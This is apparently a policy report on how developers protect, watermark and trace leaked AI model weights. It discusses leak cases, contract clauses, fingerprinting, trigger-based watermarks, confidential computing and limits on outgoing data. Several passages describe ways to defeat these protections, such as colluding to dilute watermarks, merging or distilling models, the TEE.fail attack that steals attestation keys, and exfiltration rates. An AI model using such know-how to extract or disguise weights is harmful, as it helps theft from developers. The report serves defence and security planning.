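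The film industry's lawyers reacted fairly quickly, sending 66 letters between 4 and 23 November to demand that websites remove the program or links to it. About 25 of the sites came down. By the time the association sued, on 27 December, the program had been on or linked from at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries. The lawsuit made things worse, as programmers responded by handing out copies at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to spread it.

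One defendant, Andrew Bunner, had put DeCSS on his website because he thought it would help Linux users play DVDs. A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing it, reasoning that otherwise a thief could destroy any secret by posting it widely enough. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order could be compatible with free speech if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back for a decision on whether it did.

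In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal reversed the order. The association had not shown that the technology was still secret when Bunner posted it, and much evidence suggested it was public by the time of the lawsuit. The judges saw no justification for forbidding people to disclose what everyone already knew. They also rejected the idea that anyone who repeated the information was liable just because they knew of its dubious origin, since in a famous case that would cover nearly everybody who had read the news.

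Under the court's reasoning, a developer's secret can remain protected after an obscure or short-lived post, as long as it does not become generally known to competitors and others who would value it. The person who first took the secret may still owe damages even after everyone else is free to use it. The court was reviewing a preliminary order based on limited evidence, so it did not finally decide whether CSS was still a trade secret.

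On this reasoning, Meta probably lost any trade secret in the first LLaMA weights within days, well before it complained to GitHub, though it could still have sued the leaker. Mistral's position was weaker. Mensch had asked only for attribution, so people who downloaded Miqu later could reasonably have claimed that Mistral accepted its publication. Both companies lost protection only for the leaked version and could keep newer models secret.

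### Other claims against strangers

The film studios did win in New York, where in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on publishing DeCSS (Los Angeles Times, 2004). That case relied on a federal law against tools for getting around copy protection. The films on the discs were still under copyright, so it did not matter that the unscrambling method was no longer secret. A developer that encrypts its weights would struggle to use the same law if the weights are not protected by copyright.

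Some developers try to bind later recipients of a model to their terms. Mistral AI's research licence requires anybody who passes on a copy to include a notice of the licence, and later recipients get their permission directly from Mistral. But researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, according to Henderson and Lemley. Somebody who downloads a copy without the notice hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. Developers of open-source software can still claim copyright infringement against anybody who copies their work without a licence, but model developers can't do the same if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

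The main US law against computer hacking has also become less useful. Courts used to apply it to people who had permission to use a computer but broke the owner's rules. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so an employee who was allowed to open a model file probably doesn't break this law merely by misusing the file. Outsiders who use another person's login to reach a model they were never allowed to use, as in the Mythos case, are more likely to be liable. The developer may not want to sue them anyway, since it would have to explain in public how they got in.

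### Publishing a model can bring lawsuits

Runway succeeded in keeping Stable Diffusion 1.5 online but then had to defend it in court. Artists sued Stability and two other companies in California in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. The claims against Stability concern versions 2.0 and XL 1.0, and those against Runway concern version 1.5, so each company is defending mainly the models it published.

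In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether the artists' claims against Runway were strong enough to continue. The simplest claim is that Runway copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Runway did not ask him to dismiss it. The artists also argue that the finished model is an infringing copy or adaptation of their work, and that Runway distributed their pictures whenever it distributed the model. Their brief, *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, covers these theories in separate sections.

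Orrick let both theories go forward. They depend on whether the model contains the artists' pictures in some form, and he did not think storing them as mathematical representations would necessarily matter. At this stage he had to assume the artists' factual claims were true, so he did not decide whether the model actually contains the pictures.

The artists also accuse Runway of inducing others to infringe their copyrights by giving the model away. Runway replied that the artists had quoted only Stability's executives, not its own. Orrick allowed the inducement claim too. He relied on allegations that Runway had helped train the model, and so knew how it used the pictures, and that Runway had encouraged downloads by putting the model on popular coding websites. He dismissed the artists' claims about the removal of copyright information from their pictures.

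The case has been a lot of work for Runway. By January 2026 it had handed over 22,984 documents, about five times as many as Stability, and more than 60 terabytes of training data, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). The next major hearing is not until 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It will cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether either side should win without a trial. Runway may well win. In 2025 two other judges of the same court found, on different grounds, that training an AI model on copyrighted books was fair use, though McCabe points out that one of them left the question of harm to authors' markets largely open.

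Runway is also a defendant in Evox Productions' lawsuit over Evox's car photographs (EVOX Productions, *Complaint for Copyright Infringement*, July 2026). Hugging Face, which hosted the model, is a defendant too, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). In October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that training was fair use and that Evox had sued too late.

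Permission from Stability would not have protected Runway against either lawsuit, because Stability could not grant rights to other people's pictures. Partners that share the right to publish a model should therefore also decide who pays if someone sues over it. Mistral promises to defend customers against claims that its products infringe intellectual property, but not if the customer has broken its terms or received the model for beta testing. An early-access customer that published a test model could face claims from both Mistral and the artists, photographers or writers whose work was used to train it.

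### The clauses applied to four releases

The table gives judgments about what each clause would probably have done if both parties had agreed to it. Some of the real contracts may have contained similar terms. "Supported a claim" means the clause would have helped the developer in court but would not have prevented the release or revealed who was responsible.

| Clause | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Miqu | LLaMA | Mythos |
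|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and consent to publish | Probably prevented it | Supported a claim | Supported a claim | No effect, since nobody claimed a right to share access |
| Confidentiality | Might have prevented it | Supported a claim | Supported a claim | Supported a claim |
| Duties passed on to staff and subcontractors | No effect, since Runway itself chose to publish | Might have prevented it | Supported a claim if an applicant's colleague was responsible | Might have prevented it |
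| Named machines and users | Might have prevented it if Runway could not keep its own copy | Might have prevented it by giving fewer people access | Supported a claim | Supported a claim |
| Audit | No effect | Might have identified the source afterwards | Little effect, with so many recipients | Might have identified the source afterwards |
| Notice of a leak | No effect | Might have identified the source, if the customer knew | Little effect | Might have identified the source sooner, if the vendor noticed |
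| Deletion of old versions | No effect | Might have prevented it | No effect, since the leak came within about a week | No effect, since there was no file |
| Agreed damages | Might have prevented it by making publication too expensive | Supported a claim against the customer | Supported a claim, though an individual could not have paid much | Supported a claim against the vendor |

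## How can a developer tell which recipient leaked a copy?

A developer can enforce a confidentiality clause only if it knows which recipient broke it. When a file turns up on a public site, the developer has to find out whether the file is its model and, if so, whose copy it is. A model fingerprint, which is a feature of the weights or answers that comes from the model's own training, helps with the first question, but every recipient's copy has the same one. To tell the copies apart, the developer has to put a different recipient watermark in each before sending it.

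*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both techniques, also distinguishes a fingerprint, which is already in the model, from a watermark, which somebody adds on purpose. Other researchers use the terms less consistently. Some train a model to give a set response to a secret prompt and call this "instructional fingerprinting", while others call much the same method "backdoor watermarking".

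### Recognizing a model

A developer can easily recognize an exact copy by comparing its weights with the original's. But people often change a leaked model before passing it on. They may rename it, quantize it or train it further, and quantizing or further training can change every weight.

A fingerprint taken from the weights has to survive such changes. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, HuRef calculates features of the weights that stay the same if somebody rearranges the weights. Another method computes statistics for the attention weights in each layer, which a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others, and checks whether those statistics rise and fall from layer to layer in the same way in both models. A third lines up the most informative blocks of weights in the two models and measures how similar they are. A developer can also feed both models the same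 text and compare the intermediate numbers they compute.

These methods normally require the leaked file, or at least some view of the model's internal workings. If somebody runs a leaked model behind a website, the developer may see only its answers. The developer can ask carefully chosen questions and compare the replies with its own model's, but similar replies are weaker evidence because one model can be trained to imitate another.

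Models can also imitate each other's writing style without extra training. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied services that relay customers' requests to an AI model and might secretly switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. A program that recognized models by their writing scored 0.97 at detecting DeepSeek in place of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. When DeepSeek took over a conversation that Sonnet had begun, the score fell to 0.72, because DeepSeek copied the style of the earlier replies. For a switch to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

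Tests can also wrongly flag honest services. Tian found that tests calibrated on fresh conversations could do this in long ones, in the worst case every time. The remedy was to have the claimed model continue the same conversation several times and check whether the suspicious reply was consistent with those continuations. On two closed models, this wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, and it caught 81% of dishonest ones after four replies. A developer looking for a leaked model could use this method, since it can always run its own model on the same conversation. But a 5.6% false-positive rate is far too high for a flag alone to justify an accusation.

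Cryptography can give a much firmer answer, but only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Anthropic published a system for this, FlashProve, in early November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The company serving a model uses it to prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. A user could check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer itself. A pirate service has no reason to do this extra computing to prove that it is running somebody else's model.

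### The Numbat claim

Fingerprints can also help expose false claims of a leak. At the start of November 2026, people were discussing a Hugging Face page on which an anonymous uploader, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to be publishing an unfinished Anthropic model. The uploader described it as a checkpoint from the company's next Mythos-class training run, taken at step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000. It supposedly had about 14 trillion weights and took up 7.72 terabytes, split into 772 files.

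The Chinese outlet 新智元 announced in the headline of *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) that a "godlike" Anthropic model had leaked, but acknowledged later in the article that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's.

Burner22 gave four reasons to believe the claim. The first was that the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a comment with instructions for staff to remove something "when we launch numbat". Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) in March that it had accidentally included the tool's internal source code in a release, and about 500,000 lines leaked. But if the comment is there, anyone who read the leaked code could have borrowed the name seven months later.

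The second reason was that the model's design matched what people would expect from Anthropic's next large model, but a forger would naturally choose such a design. The other two reasons were that the numbers in the files were in a valid format and that the files' sizes and tables of contents agreed with each other. A program could generate 772 files of random numbers that would pass both tests.

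The weight count on the Hugging Face page doesn't prove that the model is fake, either. The site's automatic count was 6.8 trillion, about half of what burner22 claimed, but burner22 also said that the copy was quantized to 4 bits per weight. A byte holds two such weights, so if the site was counting bytes, there would be 13.6 trillion weights. The total size is also consistent with the claim. The format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight, and at that rate 7.72 terabytes holds about 13.7 trillion weights. These matches don't prove that the model is real, because burner22 could have done the same arithmetic to make a fake look consistent.

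Anthropic could settle the matter quickly by comparing one of the files with its own checkpoint from that step, if it has one. Outsiders don't have the original weights, but they could check that the numbers look like those of a trained model, that they don't resemble any published model, and that the model can continue a piece of text sensibly. If it passed all three tests, it would probably have come from a leading developer, since hardly anyone else could afford to train a model of that size.

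Running it would be difficult, though. Burner22 wrote that the weights alone would fill about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The page listed only the first of the 772 weight files, and burner22 told people to be patient while the rest uploaded. Burner22 also supplied custom software for loading the model, and running an anonymous stranger's code is risky. Comparing the model's answers with Claude's would not help much, because burner22 said it had not yet had the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That is plausible for an unfinished model, but someone posting a fake could say the same thing to explain why it didn't sound like Claude.

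Even if the model is genuine, someone other than a partner may have leaked it. Burner22 described it as a copy made automatically for the team that tests Anthropic's checkpoints. Anthropic's own staff, its cloud host or an intruder might have had access to such a copy. A developer that marks only the copies it sends to customers cannot trace one that leaks from its own test system.

### Marking each recipient's copy

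A recipient watermark works in five steps:

1. The developer assigns each recipient a code, usually a long string of zeros and ones, and enters it in a private register.
2. It embeds the code by changing the weights in a way that does not noticeably affect the model's answers.
3. It delivers the marked copy to that recipient and to nobody else.
4. If a copy leaks, the developer gets hold of it and recovers the code, perhaps with a few errors.
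5. It compares the recovered code with every code in the register and looks for one that is too similar to be a coincidence.

The method depends on careful record-keeping. A clerk who enters the wrong company's name, or sends two customers the same file, can cause a false accusation even if the code is read correctly. A sensible developer would read the code back from each copy before sending it. The developer also has to guard the unmarked original, because a leaked copy of that file would not show who leaked it.

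Unlike the personal download link in the LLaMA torrent, a watermark stays with the file after the recipient has downloaded it.

Training a separate version of a large model for every customer would cost far too much, so practical methods edit a finished model. The edits must not make the model perform worse, or customers will complain.

### Reordering the neurons

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Pierre Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires particularly little computation. It works because many different arrangements of a model's weights give exactly the same answers.

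Each layer of a language model contains a row of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by one set of weights, applies a fixed function to the result, and multiplies that by a second set of weights. The layer then adds up the neurons' contributions. The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so the developer can swap two neurons, along with their weights, without changing it.

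The layer's output is W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights, and σ is the fixed function. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons, and Pᵀ the matrix that puts them back. The developer replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, so the new output is W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Because σ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before or after it gives the same result, and the expression becomes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x). Pᵀ and P cancel, leaving the original W₂σ(W₁x).

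To store a code, the developer chooses two orders for the neurons in a layer and lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1. Doing this in 64 layers gives a 64-bit code. With 16 possible orders per layer, each layer could store four bits, so the same code would need only 16 layers. The developer recovers the code by comparing each layer of the leaked copy with the original to see which permitted order fits best.

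Fernandez and colleagues also used rescaling. Doubling some weights and halving others can leave the model's output unchanged, just as 6 × 4 equals 12 × 2. None of these changes requires training, so preparing another customer's copy takes almost no computation. In their experiments, the marks withstood fine-tuning (further training), quantization and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

The method requires the developer to compare the leaked copy with its original weights, which is rarely a problem. A more serious limitation is that the mark doesn't change the model's answers, so the developer can't read it from them. If a leaker sells access to the model through a website and never publishes the file, the developer can't check for the mark unless it obtains the weights some other way, for example through a court.

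### Marking a mixture-of-experts model

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents PPMoE, a method that can also work from a model's output. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called the router chooses a few experts to use. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. Many leading models have this design, and some are now efficient enough for customers to run on their own machines.

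PPMoE hides the code in the router's choices. The developer gives each customer an eight-digit code, such as 31020501, with digits from 0 to 5. For each position in the code, it invents a secret trigger, such as a nonsense word, that customers are very unlikely to type by accident. It also picks a layer near the middle of the model and reserves a different group of experts there for each digit. If a prompt begins with the first trigger, the router in this customer's copy should choose the experts for 3. In another customer's copy, the same trigger might select the experts for 0. Without the trigger, the router should behave normally.

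The developer marks the model by changing the attention weights that come before the routers and experts, because changing the routers or experts themselves could easily damage the model. It makes these changes with adapters. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which the developer adds to the existing weights W to get W + BA. The result is the same size as W, so the marked model runs as fast as the original.

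The adapters make the method practical for many customers because the developer trains them only once. An eight-digit code with six possible values per digit needs 48 adapters. Each customer's copy gets eight of these, one for each digit, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. It is difficult to stop eight adapters in the same model from interfering with each other, so Liu, Shin and Wang account for this in training.

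A developer with the leaked file can recover the code by entering the triggers and watching which experts the router chooses. The developer can also identify which adapters are in the attention weights by examining those weights directly. Without the file, the developer can check the model's next-word probabilities, which shift when the router chooses different experts. PPMoE also includes a statistical comparison with the unmarked model, to avoid accusing anyone on the basis of an unmarked copy.

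Liu, Shin and Wang tested PPMoE on five mixture-of-experts models and seven standard sets of test questions. They identified the right customer with at least 98.8% accuracy from a model's output and, at best, 100% from its weights. The marks barely affected the models' performance. The output test requires the model's probabilities for each word, but a pirate website may show only the finished text. The researchers regard this test as a preliminary or supporting check, and expect a developer in a serious dispute to examine the weights.

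### An example with 20 recipients

Suppose a developer lends a model to 20 companies and marks each company's copy with a random 64-bit code. It decides in advance to accuse a company only if at least 56 of the 64 bits in the leaked copy match that company's code. It allows up to eight mismatches because someone may have changed the model after receiving it.

An unrelated code agrees with any given company's code at each position with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 56 agreements is therefore the number of ways to get eight or fewer disagreements, divided by the number of possible codes:

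[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,8)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 64. The answer is about 2.8 in 10 billion. With 20 companies in the register, the chance that an unrelated code matches any of them is about 20 times as high, or 6 in a billion. A false accusation is therefore much more likely to result from a mistake in the register or a fault in the software that reads the mark than from coincidence.

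The developer could also fail to recognize the real leaker. If changes to the model corrupt each bit with a 5% chance, the leaked code will have about three errors on average, and the chance of more than eight, which would hide the leaker, is 0.4%. At a 10% chance per bit, the developer would miss the leaker 19% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 52 would cut that to about 1% but raise the chance of a false match to about 5 in a million, which still seems low enough for the developer to start asking questions.

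### When recipients combine their copies

A leaker is much more likely to escape identification if another recipient helps. Suppose two of the 20 companies mix their copies, so that each bit of the leaked code comes from one or the other at random. Their codes agree at about 32 of the 64 positions, so both companies match the leaked code there. At the other 32 positions, each company matches about half the bits. Each company therefore matches the leaked code at about 32 + 16 = 48 positions, well short of the threshold of 56. The chance that either company reaches the threshold is about 2%.

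The mixture still contains evidence against both companies. An innocent company would match at 32 positions on average, and the chance that any of the 18 innocent companies reaches 48 is less than 1 in 1,000. The developer could lower its threshold, as the table shows, but it would then catch each of the two only a little more than half the time.

| Bits needed for a match | Chance that an unrelated code matches one of 20 companies | Chance of missing a lone leaker if 10% of bits are corrupted | Chance of catching a given one of two companies that mix copies |
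|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Less than 1 in a trillion | 78% | 0.01% |
| 56 | 6 in a billion | 19% | 1% |
| 52 | 5 in a million | 1% | 16% |
| 48 | 8 in 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | 57% |

The evidence against each company weakens as more companies mix their copies. If five do so in the same way, each matches the leaked copy at only about 38 positions, and an innocent company could easily match that many by chance.

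Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes for this problem in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998). Their term "fingerprinting" refers to what this report calls recipient watermarking. They assumed that colluders can find and change the mark only where their copies differ. If every colluder's copy has a 1 at some position, they can't tell that the position is part of the mark, so the leaked copy will have a 1 there too.

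Their basic code is easiest to follow with four recipients and three blocks of bits:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1s | All 1s | All 1s |
| B | All 0s | All 1s | All 1s |
| C | All 0s | All 0s | All 1s |
| D | All 0s | All 0s | All 0s |

The developer scatters the bits through the model in a secret order, so the recipients can't tell which block a bit belongs to. If A, C and D combine their copies, they can't distinguish blocks 1 and 2, because each of them has the same value throughout both. Whatever mixture they choose, the two blocks should end up with roughly the same proportion of 1s. If the proportions in a leaked copy clearly differ, B must have taken part. Similarly, a clear difference between blocks 2 and 3 implicates C. Only A has any 1s in block 1, so a 1 there implicates A, and a 0 in block 3 implicates D.

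The blocks have to be long because the proportions in short ones could differ by chance. For 20 recipients and a 1% chance of error, the basic code needs more than 100,000 bits. Boneh and Shaw also found a shorter version for cases where only a few recipients collude. They proved that no code can eliminate errors once two or more recipients collude.

Gábor Tardos later found a much shorter code, whose length grows with the square of the number of colluders. Under his original formula, a code that protects against two colluders takes about 5,600 bits if the chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient is to be at most one in a million. Other researchers have since shortened the code, but it is still far longer than 64 bits. A model with billions of weights has enough room for such a code, but the developer must be able to embed and read every bit without harming the model.

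PPMoE assigns Tardos-type codes. Liu, Shin and Wang report that it resists customers who average their weights together, up to a group size the developer can choose within limits set by the number of available codes and the number of customers. To resist larger groups, the developer would need longer codes or fewer customers, so it could not hand out all 1.7 million combinations in the eight-digit example and still expect to catch colluders.

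Nobody has reported collusion in any of the leaks described earlier. An employee who uploads a file out of enthusiasm is unlikely to look for a partner at another company first. Collusion is more plausible if somebody stands to make money from the model, or if an intruder has broken into two customers' systems.

### Quantization, fine-tuning and merging

People usually modify a leaked model for reasons unrelated to its mark. They quantize it to fit on a cheaper computer or fine-tune it for a particular job.

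A mark based on the order of neurons should survive both quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization rounds the weights, and fine-tuning tends to make small changes to many of them, but neither reorders the neurons. A neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so the developer can usually still recognize it after each has changed slightly. This fits the results of Fernandez and colleagues, although they did not test the mixture-of-experts design that has since become common.

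PPMoE's mark is more delicate in principle, because the trigger must keep influencing the router, but Liu, Shin and Wang found it robust against several attempts to remove it. They assumed that the leaker had limited computing power and could not train an equivalent model or build an imitation from a very large number of the original's answers. That assumption is reasonable for a customer's employee, but not for a government or a rival AI company.

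Marks are harder to preserve when models are merged. People often average the weights of two models to combine their abilities, which dilutes any mark the developer put into one of them. Averaging two copies with differently ordered neurons would usually ruin the model, because it would blend unrelated neurons. This gives the reordering method some protection against recipients who carelessly combine their copies.

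Merging can also make it hard to tell whose model was copied. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, fingerprints taken from the weights typically survive mild fine-tuning but work poorly after merging or distillation, unless they were specifically designed to handle it. A distilled model learns from the original's answers rather than copying its weights, so the developer has no weights to match. The developer might still show from the distilled model's answers that someone had imitated its model, but it would have trouble showing which customer supplied the answers used for training.

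### From the customer's copy to the person

Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked. If a bank keeps the model on a server that 20 employees can reach, all 20 have access to the same marked file. To find the person responsible, the bank has to check its records of who opened or copied the file, and it may not have kept any. It may also discover that an intruder or a subcontractor took the file. The developer could narrow the search by issuing a separately marked copy for every server, but employees usually share servers.

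The customer may also deny that the leak came from its side. The developer made the marked copy and could have leaked it by mistake, so it needs to show that it deleted its own copy after delivery or kept it secure.

A developer can read a watermark only after finding a leaked copy. Mistral linked the watermarked Miqu file to a customer within days, but strangers were already running it, and identifying the exact leaker on the first day would not have recovered their copies.

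## How can a partner run a model without being able to copy it?

To prevent a leak rather than just trace it, a developer has to let partners use the model without letting them copy the weights. It can keep the weights on servers that the partner cannot open, or send them in encrypted form to a machine that decrypts them only in protected memory. Google already offers its Gemini models on machines like this. Such a machine would probably stop an employee like the one who leaked Miqu from copying the weights, but a partner with skilled engineers and physical possession of the machine might still get them out.

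### From the developer's servers to a plain file

A developer has the most control when it runs the model on its own servers. Only the developer's staff and anyone who operates the data center for it could copy the weights. The customer always gets the current version and doesn't have to buy hardware, but needs an internet connection and must send its data to the developer.

A cloud company can run the model in an account that customers can't open, but the developer gives up some control. Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services all offer models this way. A bank that already keeps its records with one of these companies can use the model without adding another supplier's servers. However, the cloud company's administrators may be able to copy the weights. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that a company supplying the computers can normally read anything in their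 memory. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to keep its own staff out, promises this in its service terms, and had an outside security firm check the design.

A developer can also put a sealed machine in the customer's building. Google Cloud sells a system called Google Distributed Cloud, which ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. Google manages the system, and customers can connect it to the internet or keep it "air-gapped", with no outside connection. In April 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini on the newest of these machines, protected by confidential computing. According to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. The article's headline adds that the model vanishes when the server is unplugged.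 That would fit a design that keeps the decrypted weights only in working memory, which empties when the power goes off.

A sealed machine lets the customer keep its records in the building, run the model offline, and get answers without sending requests to a distant data center. The customer's staff should not be able to copy the weights without defeating the machine's protections, but they have plenty of time alone with it to try.

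Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described OpenAI's plan to install the model with Microsoft's help and share it with scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The laboratories' scientists can use the model for secret work that they could never send to OpenAI's servers.

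OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it encrypted the weights against the laboratory's own administrators. Even if the administrators can read the file, they would have to get it off a classified network and risk prison to leak it. A bank or a software company can't offer OpenAI that kind of protection.

The developer has the least control when it hands over a plain file. Mistral and Cohere both let customers run models on their own machines. The customer can work offline, adapt the model, and keep using it for as long as its hardware lasts. Without further protection, anyone with administrator access to those machines can copy the model. Miqu leaked from a customer that had this kind of file.

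### Confidential computing, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But to run a model, a computer has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory, where an administrator could copy them. Researchers have found ways to calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but these are still too slow for large AI models. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.

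Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could use this to put a model on a cloud company's or customer's machines. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) The main steps are:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the partner. The partner can copy the encrypted file but can't use it without the key.
2. The partner's machine starts a loading program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Even the operating system can't read this area's memory, and the hardware disables the tools that programmers normally use to look inside a running program.
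3. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys, one that locks messages and one that unlocks them. It never reveals the unlocking key.
4. The processor calculates a short code, called a hash, from the loading program and the software beneath it. Any change to that software would change the hash. The processor then signs the hash and the locking key with a secret built into the hardware. This signed statement is an attestation.
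5. A key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the program that the developer approved. If both are correct, it uses the locking key to send back the key to the weights.
6. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and begins to answer requests. Only the answers come out.

If an employee of the partner changes the loading program to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the hash will no longer match, and the key server will not send the key. The employee could take the encrypted file home, but a home computer could not produce a valid attestation.

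Large models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate from the computer's main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia's H100 and some other GPUs have a protected mode in which they receive encrypted weights and produce their own attestations. The developer can restrict other GPUs to the protected program, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this method as "not airtight". They also do not address the connections between GPUs, although the biggest models need many GPUs working together.

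Confidential computing can hide a model's weights from the partner running it, or hide a customer's data from the developer. A product described by that term may do only one of these, so a developer that wants to keep a partner from copying its model needs a system built to protect the weights. In its announcement about Gemini, Nvidia emphasizes that customers' prompts and training data stay encrypted. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service is designed to hide prompts and answers from Cohere and its suppliers.

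### What the developer still has to trust

Whoever controls the key server can get the weights. Using the cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the rules about who receives the key. The cloud company might also be able to bypass those rules. The developer can avoid both problems by running its own key server, if it has the expertise to build a secure one. The developer can also put the key server inside the protected memory, so the key never leaves it. For a particularly dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

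An air-gapped machine can't contact a key server at the developer's offices, so it needs one on site. If the customer runs that server and only software rules protect the key, the customer's administrators could change the rules and decrypt the model. The key server therefore has to be as well protected from the customer as the model is.

The loading program also has to be trustworthy, since it handles the decrypted weights. The developer wants to know that it won't leak the model, and the customer wants to know that it won't leak the customer's data, so both need to inspect the source code. They also need to know that the finished program matches that code. One solution is for each to build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

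If someone discovers a flaw in an approved program, the key server has to stop accepting that version. Otherwise an attacker could install the old version, obtain a genuine attestation for it, and use the flaw to extract the weights. An air-gapped machine's key server will keep accepting the flawed version until someone brings it an update.

Finally, the developer has to trust the chips. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can forge the attestation in step 4 and make the key server send the model's key to an unprotected program. The researchers also showed they could use the stolen keys to defeat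 the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD, whose processors were both vulnerable, responded that their products were not meant to withstand physical attacks.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Outsiders rarely have both in a guarded data center, but a customer may have both in its own server room. A locked case that erases the keys when opened would make the attack harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) had already warned that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, but the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

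The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says only that the technology should keep such attacks from being "economically or logically viable". Whether it succeeds depends on the partner. A rival developer or a foreign government might spend months of engineers' time to obtain a leading model. The employee who leaked Miqu only had to copy a file, and probably would not have taken a server apart to get it.

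Mistral probably could not have used this protection for Miqu, because RAND still considered the GPU version unready for commercial use in mid-2024, months after the leak. Developers that share model files with partners today have more options.

Confidential computing protects the file but doesn't control who uses the model, so it would not have prevented the Mythos leak.

### Letting researchers change a model they cannot read

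Some researchers need to retrain a model or study its internal workings. RAND describes a way for them to retrain it without seeing its weights. The researcher sends data to a server, which returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher then works out how that output should change and sends back corrections, which the server uses to adjust the weights.

The developer has to design such a service carefully, because if a function returns even a single weight, someone could call it billions of times and collect the whole model. RAND also notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need to read all the weights, so they wouldn't work under such restrictions. Meta could have offered LLaMA through a service like this, but some of the research it hoped to encourage would have been much harder.

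RAND's more flexible option is to let researchers run any code on a secure server while limiting how much data can leave it.

### How quickly could the weights leave?

Limits on outgoing data work because model files are large and most answers are small. The table shows how long copying a model with 70 billion weights would take at four speeds, at 16 bits per weight and quantized to 4 bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | 16-bit file (140 gigabytes) | 4-bit file (35 gigabytes) |
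|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 39 hours | 10 hours |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 40 years | 10 years |

An ordinary office connection offers hardly any protection. Even at 1 megabyte per second, an employee who started copying on Friday evening could have the full file by Sunday morning, or the quantized copy by Saturday morning. A limit this loose is useful only if unusual traffic sets off an alarm and someone responds to it over the weekend.

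The slowest speed in the table is RAND's example of a safe limit for researchers who can run their own code. At that speed, someone could remove 3.5 gigabytes per year, or 1% of a 350-gigabyte model. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte per month, with perhaps 50 researchers in all. One researcher would need almost three years to remove the 35-gigabyte copy, but all 50 together could do it in three weeks, so a quota for each person isn't enough for a model this small. RAND had models of at least a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in mind.

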